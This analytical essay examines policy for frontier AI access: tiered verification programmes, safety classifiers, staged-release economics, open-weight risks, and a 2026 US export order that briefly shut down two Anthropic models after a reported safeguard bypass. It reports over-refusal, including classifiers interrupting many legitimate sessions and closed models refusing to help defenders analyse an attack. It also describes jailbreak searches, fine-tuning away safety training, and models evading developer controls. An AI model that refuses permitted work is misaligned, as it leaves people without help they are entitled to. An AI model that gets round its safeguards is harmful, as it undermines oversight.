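Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety test of an open-weight model shows little about the altered versions other people make from it. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models with less than $200 of computing. Other researchers removed protections from a hosted model through the service that lets customers train it further, but a developer can detect that and close the account. Licence terms are a weak substitute for this kind of control. Özcan, Petropoulos and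 Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military work that their licence forbade.

Control over a hosted model has limits too. Withdrawing the model stops further use but does not disable attack code that people have already saved. Monitoring requires records of what customers type, which a bank or hospital may not want to share. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps such records for 30 days by default. It plans to let business customers store them on their own systems, where automated monitoring can still check them.

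### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. It gave access to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and later to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the people who maintain critical software fix its flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

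In June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing's members. When someone asked Fable about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers were supposed to redirect the request to an older, weaker model. They also checked for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Mythos 5 answered the cybersecurity requests itself. Anthropic planned another version for biologists, without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones, so that each group would get only the dangerous abilities its work required.

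Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, and they intervened in less than 5% of sessions. That rate still affects a lot of people. If the classifiers interrupt 40,000 sessions out of a million, and 100 of the million are malicious, then 39,900 of the interrupted sessions are legitimate even if the classifiers catch all 100 malicious ones.

Export controls took both models offline for a time in June, but Anthropic kept offering them as a pair when it updated them. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September, reported that the cyber safeguards interrupted users of the company's coding tool about 60% fewer times per session. Fable could now look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them. The biology safeguards intervened 85% less often on elementary biology and medical questions. On a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos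 5.1 scored 60.9%. Because the two are the same model, the gap gives some idea of how much the safeguards hinder ordinary technical work.

Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Fable was available to all users and invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos.

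The arrangement fails if users can get Fable to do what Mythos does. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch users before they succeed. Rescorla (2026), a computer security specialist, thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. Both could be right, because safeguards that a skilled spy agency can defeat may still stop most criminals.

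### Who qualifies

Under rules that Anthropic updated in October, vetted security workers can apply for three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them:

| Level | Who can apply | Permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
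| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | The same for critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual must show government identification. A Red Team applicant must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use, and must supply proof of its work. A small testing firm, for instance, needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government. At every level the company prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

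OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it added access levels, with stricter identity checks for more powerful capabilities. Users at the highest level could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer sensitive requests than the standard model. Axios contrasted this wider access with the roughly 40 organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI followed with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The two companies' approaches have become more alike now that Anthropic also accepts individuals.

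Vetting establishes who someone is, which is only a rough guide to what they will do. The army researcher the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed vetting. People who haven't been vetted can also gain access to the accounts of those who have. CSIS's *Who Pays?* notes reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite its heavy restrictions.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving people the results of a model's work instead of the model itself. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use Mythos to scan their own code and suggest repairs, which a person must approve. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is much lower when users can't type instructions to the model, because they can't steer it towards an attack. Some danger remains, since an attacker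 could also use a list of flaws in a widely used program.

### Gains for defenders, costs for everyone else

Anthropic reports that Glasswing's members have used its models to secure critically important software. Its June announcement gives no figure for attacks prevented, which would be hard to count. Finding more flaws may also help attackers. When a company publishes a repair, it reveals where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install the repair becomes an easier target. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats this as one of the main questions about Glasswing.

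That study also reports that independent researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards had no access to Mythos Preview, although evaluators found it far better at this work than any public model. These researchers can now apply for Defense Access. In September, Anthropic excluded defenders outside the United States by limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

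The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed how refusals by AI models can hinder defenders. When the company wanted to analyse the attacker's code, closed American models refused to help, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It ran the model on its own computers, according to CEPA, a research institute, which argues that restrictions may only delay determined attackers while leaving defenders worse off. A company in that position today could apply for Defense Access, but the two-day wait is long during a break-in.

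Even approved users can expect some refusals. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the vetting to a bank's checks on its customers, in which the bank learns what a customer normally does and looks into anything unusual. This is awkward for professional security testers, because their normal work would look suspicious if anyone else did it.

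### How long should the head start be?

Early access helps defenders only while attackers have to wait, and that wait also keeps the AI model from everyone else. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies this trade-off using an economic model in which a bank and an attacker search for the same unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one. A policymaker can give the bank early access and decide how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

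A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the cost of delay matters. Suppose the software has 16 flaws, and that each month of early access lets the bank repair half of those that remain, until there is one it can't find. After general release, an attacker has a 0.5% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and a breach costs $1 billion. With n flaws left, the expected loss is:

$1 billion × (1 − 0.995ⁿ)

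The last three columns add the benefits other people lose while they wait, at three different monthly costs. Withholding the model means keeping it from everyone else for a year, after which it is obsolete. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Early access | Flaws left | Expected loss from a breach | Total if delay costs 0.25 a month | Total if delay costs 12 a month | Total if delay costs 40 a month |
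|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| 1 month | 8 | 39 | 40 | 51 | 79 |
| 2 months | 4 | 20 | 20 | 44 | 100 |
| 3 months | 2 | 10 | 11 | 46 | 130 |
| 4 months | 1 | 5 | 6 | 53 | 165 |
| Model withheld | – | 0 | 3 | 144 | 480 |

If waiting costs almost nothing, the best policy is to withhold the model. If waiting costs $12 million a month, the best policy is to give the bank a two-month head start, and if it costs $40 million a month, the best policy is to release the model to everyone at once. Gans's economic model produces the same three outcomes.

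Gans also lets both sides decide how hard to search for flaws. A bank that must pay for all the harm from a breach will spend more on finding flaws than one that pays for half. But an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear will hurry, which cancels some of the benefit. The extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, so it may be best to make the bank pay for only part of the harm. A longer head start strengthens the case for full liability because the bank can finish more of its repairs before the attacker can respond. If delay is expensive, a short head start with partial liability may be better.

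Gans finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more situations. The head start doesn't necessarily have to be longer, because the bank that gets it also searches faster.

These policy results hold when the bank's exposure starts small. Many hospitals and schools start out more exposed, and they have to repair flaws as well as find them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which flaws queue for repair. In the model, the expected number of successful attacks grows without limit if attackers outpace either the discovery of flaws or their repair. A hospital that uses AI to find 50 flaws a month but can repair only 30 will have a backlog of 240 after a year.

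Gans's policymaker also wants what is best for society, but at present the developer usually chooses the release date. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the developer as a player that weighs public welfare against its own income and anticipates how attackers and defenders will respond. A developer that loses sales every month it delays may well choose a shorter head start than the public would want.

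### Open weights

A head start ends early if attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. In the example, if another company published one after a month, the second month would still cost other users $12 million but would no longer keep the attacker out. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore limits how long any developer can usefully hold a capability back.

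That lag has shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei, writing for Anthropic that month, thought distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. A few months is a reasonable working figure for general ability in late 2026, but the lag may be longer for a particular skill, as it was in the spring, when no public model came near Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

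Supporters of open weights consider the loss of control an advantage. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises their view that "no single company can control who uses them or how". A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and a university can inspect it and repeat an experiment on the same version. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and that many can't afford to depend on an expensive closed one. They can adapt an open model to their own legal system. When US officials considered action against Chinese models in July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights.

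Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei agreed with much of it and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology it could help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population takes years. Amodei's proposed compulsory tests would therefore cover both open and closed models, with exemptions for weaker models. Tech Policy Press likewise opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

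### Degrees of openness

Several proposals would restrict open release only for the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on credible evidence that a developer can manage the risks. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download them anonymously. Models for research and development would require registration and monitoring, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the most advanced models, and only on the developer's servers.

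Public bodies would assign each model to a tier based on its abilities, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field is, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the strictest applies. A tutoring program with advanced knowledge of viruses would go in the top tier even if its purpose were harmless. This rule makes the top tier largely capability-based, although Toh and Jain want access to be proportionate to risk as well as capability.

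Their test for safeguards would be good for any open-weight release. It checks whether the safeguards still work after someone deliberately trains the model to ignore them. If they don't, regulators should judge the model by what it can do without them. But tiers bind only developers in countries that adopt them. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be worldwide, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too.

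### What export controls can still reach

Export controls can't recall published weights, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The most promising points come before publication. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of powerful chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can inspect, although smugglers get some through. Distillation requires many requests to someone else's hosted model, so the owner can look for suspicious accounts and block them. Amodei favours action on both chips and distillation.

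Controls on the models themselves would achieve less. According to Just Security, if American developers needed a licence to send weights abroad, they would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights, which would end open access and do little about misuse at home. A ban on Chinese models would stop American businesses from using them, but Amodei points out that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. Techdirt (2026) warns that restrictions would lead the rest of the world to build on non-American tools. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mixture of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

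### Controls outside the model

Some controls, such as the screening of DNA orders that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, work whichever model an attacker uses. Most people who wanted to build a virus would have to order the DNA, as the horsepox team did. The supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is.

Suppose 100 people want to use AI to make a biological weapon, vetting by AI companies would stop 90% of them, and screening by DNA companies would stop 90% of the rest. One person would get past both. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, vetting stops nobody, but screening still stops all but 10. This assumes that people who evade one check are no better than others at evading the next, which is optimistic. It also assumes that every DNA supplier screens its orders, because a customer turned away by one company will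 try another.

For cyberattacks, the equivalent is to repair the software. Once a flaw is fixed, no attacker can exploit it, with or without AI. Much of the world's software relies on open-source components that volunteers maintain, often without money or staff for security. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that find and repair flaws in such projects. Bengio and colleagues mention the more ambitious idea of having AI rewrite large bodies of old code to make them more secure.

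Patches help only once people install them, and a hospital may run the same equipment for a decade. Improving DNA screening also takes time, because governments have to write the rules and suppliers have to adopt them. If an open-weight model with a dangerous ability is likely to appear within months of the first closed one, most of this work has to start before either model exists.

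## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did on 12 June 2026 after an order from the US government. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was the safeguarded version, and Mythos 5 was less restricted.

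### From release to shutdown

Anthropic told the government several times that it would release Fable on 9 June, and officials did not object, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called the administration about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning.

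Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., allowed the company 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

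### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence for a specific item. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. In this one, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

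Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in California as well as a customer in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, who may have included people needed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic did not collect its users' nationality, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out, and the order left no time to start. Checking the account holder's nationality would not have been enough, because an American company might have foreign employees, who might use Fable without knowing it through a tool the company had built. Anthropic cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to continue, but kept its older models available.

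Lawyers questioned whether the Commerce Department had the power to restrict the models. The letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Using that regulation to restrict foreigners from every country was "without precedent", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

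Fable users see the model's answers but never its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such access as releasing the technology. The government could reply that access lets foreign rivals distill the model. But people can also recover source code, with difficulty, from a compiled program, which the deemed-export rule does not cover. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face. The framework fits the weights best, but controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary users. A ban on all foreign use would have to rest on the claim that Fable's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

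No court settled the question. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence. He did not explain what such users could do with Fable that they could not do with other models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the bypass serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that people would soon gain access to the abilities Anthropic had warned about. This was a better argument for the restrictions than anything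 the bypass had produced so far, because one gap in the safeguards is some evidence of others. Anthropic had also spent months describing the underlying abilities as dangerous. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that governments eventually believe companies that describe their products as munitions.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws. It then gave other models the same task. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code to demonstrate an attack using one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

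This comparison tests marginal risk, and by that standard the bypass gave attackers almost nothing. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, not what a hostile intelligence service would have obtained with more time. On that question, Anthropic pointed to its pre-launch tests, which had found no universal jailbreak.

Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend and was preparing for a public share sale. The government's letters, as reporters have quoted them, give legal grounds and conditions but no test results. The company has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line". More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

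On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether the worrying capability was unique to these models and whether officials had evaluated all models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July. He testified that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, makes such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them to.

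Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official gave Axios a different reason for singling out the company, saying that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That reason concerns the underlying model's potential, and it would have applied equally on 9 June, before anyone had reported a bypass.

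### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 members, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense only if officials were considering who would use it. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks". It also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations, so working for a trusted organisation now counted for more than their nationality.

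Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

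Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to lend them staff and computing power. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to work towards a voluntary industry standard. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The arrangement resembles a medicine's conditional approval, except that it binds one company through a private letter. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that it showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

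### A scale for bypasses

Anthropic thought part of the problem was that companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is. It began drafting a four-part scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Part | What earns a high score | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass gives even experts much more than existing tools do | Potential, relative to what is already available |
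| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack | Potential |
| Ease of weaponization | Little skill or effort is needed to turn it into an attack | Exposure |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find | Exposure |

The last two parts concern exposure because they affect how many people could use the bypass and how soon. Assessors add the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores works roughly like multiplying the factors in a risk estimate. The scale leaves out how many people want to attack and how well their targets are defended, so it cannot be used to calculate expected harm.

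If a bypass's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets the lowest level, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been serious. The same bypass would score zero today, even with the model's ability unchanged, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

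If Anthropic's account of its tests is right, the June bypass would probably also have scored zero. The company's draft scale would then have classed the event that led to the shutdown as "informational". Assessors may raise a level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Officials who saw the bypass as a warning of worse to come could have raised its level, so the scale would have clarified the disagreement but might not have ended it.

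### What would each kind of test have decided?

The order does not match what a capability test would have led to, whether officials tested the underlying model or Fable with its safeguards on. Under a test of the underlying model, officials would have restricted it from the start, whether or not Amazon had found anything. They would also have restricted American users' access, since an American criminal could do as much damage as a foreign one. If officials had instead tested Fable with its safeguards on and the reported bypass in use, they would have found nothing beyond what GPT-5.5 could do, and would have had to leave Fable alone or restrict both models.

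A risk test would have compared the expected harm from leaving Fable online with the cost of removing it. By Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures, a similar model open to the public would do $28.6 billion more damage a year without its safety filters than with them, or about $1.4 billion over the 18 days that the controls lasted. Suppose officials had seen a 5% chance that the bypass would quickly lead to one that defeated the filters altogether:

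0.05 × $1.4 billion = $70 million

Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With 100 million users, $70 million is 70 cents each, so the shutdown could easily have cost more than it saved, even though people could switch to older models. At a 50% chance, the figure is $7 each and the decision is closer. These figures could be far off, because the damage estimates mostly cover ordinary crime and the government was worried about foreign intelligence services.

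Under a risk test, officials would also have considered less drastic measures. Fable already passed suspicious requests to an older model, so Anthropic could have sent that model every request that looked related to cybersecurity while improving the filter. Most other users would have been unaffected. Sacks maintained that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and if officials believed him, they had reason to compel the company to act. But their order restricted access based on users' nationality, although the dispute was about Fable's safeguards.

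## What would rules for AI release modelled on medicines and dangerous goods require?

Anthropic learned the terms of the June 2026 order from a private letter three days after releasing the models. Laws on medicines and dangerous goods specify in advance who classifies a product, what evidence its maker must supply, who may have it and how officials get it back. Nine parts of those systems have some counterpart in AI.

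| Element | In medicines or dangerous goods | Closest AI counterpart | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Flammability tests, packing groups | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tests can miss an ability |
| Stepwise exposure | Trials on 20 people, then hundreds, then thousands | Release to larger and larger groups | A small group contains few attackers or none |
| Approval for a stated use | The disease named on the label | Permission for one kind of work | Most models have no fixed use |
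| Limits on quantity | A month's supply, a litre of acetone | Caps on requests or computing | Users can open more accounts or copy the weights |
| Packaging | Tested containers | Refusals and filters | Attackers look for the gaps |
| Licensed users | Registered doctors and pharmacies | Trusted access | Vetted people can misuse access or lose control of an account |
| Surveillance | Reports of side effects | Monitoring, incident reports | Nobody can monitor private copies |
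| Recall | Collecting the tablets | Switching off a hosted model | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Forbidden class | Explosives too sensitive to transport | A capability too dangerous to release | Another developer may release it anyway |

### What is the product?

AI products change much faster than medicines. A thalidomide capsule contains the same molecule today as it did in 1960, while Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had updated it twice by 9 November. A European Medicines Agency review takes about a year, which is longer than the five months in which all three versions appeared. In this respect, a flammability test is a better model than a drug trial, because a laboratory can finish it quickly and repeat it on the next product.

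Regulators could also separate a model from its versions, as the Dangerous Goods List separates a substance from its container. They would classify the underlying model by its most dangerous abilities, then set conditions for each version that a company wants to offer. Fable and Mythos would share a classification, as a bottle and a tanker of acetone do. If the developer changed only a filter, officials would check the filter and leave the classification alone. They would review the classification after further training, because that changes the model itself. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so its classification would have to assume that someone has already removed the safeguards, as Toh and Jain recommend.

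Approval for a stated use is harder to copy for AI. FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for patients with a particular disease, but a single approval for a general-purpose model would have to combine the benefits and risks of uses as different as homework, medical advice and writing computer viruses. Approval by use makes more sense for abilities that a developer can switch on separately, such as the attack testing that Anthropic permits for vetted security firms. Even then, permission has to depend on who is asking, because a security tester and a criminal may type the same request.

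### Small steps and small doses

Drug trials start small so that an unexpected harm injures few people. Staged release can limit the harm from a model's mistakes in the same way. If a model gives dangerous medical advice to 1 user in 10,000, a first stage of 100,000 users should produce about 10 cases, enough for the developer to notice a pattern.

Deliberate misuse is much rarer. If 1 user in 2 million wants to use the model for a mass killing, the same first stage has only about a 5% chance of including any such user. An attacker who knows about the stages can also wait for the last one. A first month without incidents is therefore very weak evidence about attacks, although it is good evidence about mistakes. Staging helps against attackers mainly by giving defenders a head start.

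The closest equivalent to a dose is the amount of computation a user can use. Anterola and colleagues found that models got further through a simulated network attack when they could use more computation, so a cap on each account should make some attacks harder. But an attacker can divide the work among 20 accounts, much as airlines once accepted pallets stacked with small packages of lithium batteries because each package was within the limit. A cap is also useless when one correct answer is enough to cause harm. That kind of information is more like thalidomide, which can cause harm with a single capsule, so the controls have to restrict who gets any at all.

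Packaging raises a different problem. Vibration in a lorry does not adapt to the design of a battery, but attackers adapt to the design of a filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

An attacker who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of success. If the developer closes the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, but someone with 20 accounts gets 200 attempts and an 87% chance. So besides the filter, the developer needs monitoring to catch repeated attempts and identity checks to stop one person from opening many accounts. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so these figures understate the risk.

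Surveillance of medicines relies on patients and doctors who want side effects found. Misuse of AI is harder to monitor because attackers hide what they do, and a hospital whose files were stolen may never learn which model the thief used. A forbidden class of models would also be hard to enforce, because developers generally find out what a model can do by training and testing it. The model therefore already exists, with weights worth stealing, before anyone can show that it belongs in the class.

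### When does drug-style approval work?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, has studied the conditions that make its methods possible. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company must run tests before it takes the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. Many laws include only one of these two parts. California, for instance, requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but gives no official the power to refuse a release because of them.

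The two halves reinforce each other. A company that faces a stricter judge than itself has reason to test more, and to test in the way the judge prefers. A drug company will also need the regulator's goodwill for its later products, as will an AI company that releases a new model every few months. Anthropic's promise of earlier government access, made to get Fable back, fits this pattern. A developer that plans to publish one set of weights and move on has no such reason to behave well.

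Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval feasible for medicines. Regulators can identify the product and the firm, have methods for measuring the risk, and can see that tests are taking place. It is hard to develop and sell a drug unnoticed, and the industry is small enough to watch. Several of these conditions exist partly because of the law. In the United States, a drug must have official investigational status while researchers study it, so the FDA knows about trials in advance. Insurers help too, because they generally pay only for recognised products.

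AI meets some of these conditions. Only about five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, and training takes large numbers of chips. Carpenter argued in an earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that approval is more feasible with fewer producers. But the number of producers will grow if training gets cheaper or if distillation lets newcomers copy the leaders. A developer can also test a model on its own servers without telling anyone, whereas a drug company cannot easily hide a trial with 3,000 patients.

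Risk measurement is probably the part of drug regulation that fits AI worst. Drug reviewers know where to look for most problems. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so reviewers have standard measurements of liver damage and enough cases for statistics. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. Carpenter's draft suggests that where probabilities are this uncertain, imagining scenarios may matter at least as much as estimating how likely they are. It mentions the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. An AI regulator might therefore need both statisticians and people who devise disaster scenarios.

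Drug rules also fit AI poorly because the harm falls on different people and responsibility is harder to assign. A bad drug mostly injures the person who takes it, who could at least read the label, while a cyberattack made with an AI model injures people who never used the model. One company may train a model, another adapt it, a third host it and a fourth build it into a product. Drug law deals with divided responsibility through a "sponsor", who applies for approval and need not be the firm that discovered the molecule. AI law could likewise name one applicant, perhaps whoever first offers a version to the public, but that would be hard to enforce against an anonymous person who posts altered weights.

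Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, but they want governments to learn from lighter rules and better tests before copying the whole system. They take no position on whether approval is the best policy even for medicines. In his draft, Carpenter adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere, which makes it easier to experiment. That is plausible for a testing requirement but less so for a decision to allow open weights, because copies of the weights would remain after the rule changed.

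### Four proposals and the burden of proof

When tests are inconclusive, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 4 of which are dangerous. Tests clear 60 harmless models, show that 2 are dangerous, and leave 38 unresolved, including the other 2 dangerous ones. If developers must prove safety, officials block all 4 dangerous models and 36 harmless ones. If officials must prove danger, the same test results let them block only 2 of the dangerous models, and the other 2 are released.

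Four proposals from late 2026 allocate this burden differently.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who must show what | Who sets the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The government must show danger | Congress, in the text of the law |
| Amodei's November outline | Training or using a much stronger model | Developers assess the risk and outsiders test the model | Officials who can block training |
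| *Guardrails for growth* | Release, and use inside the company | Developers supply evidence of safety and outsiders check it | Government, answering to Parliament |
| RAND's if-then scheme | A biological tool gains a listed ability | Someone must show that the tool has the ability | Whoever writes the list |

Anthropic's bill became public in October, when Politico obtained a confidential draft that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department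 would periodically examine each company and its models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing. A judge in Washington could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

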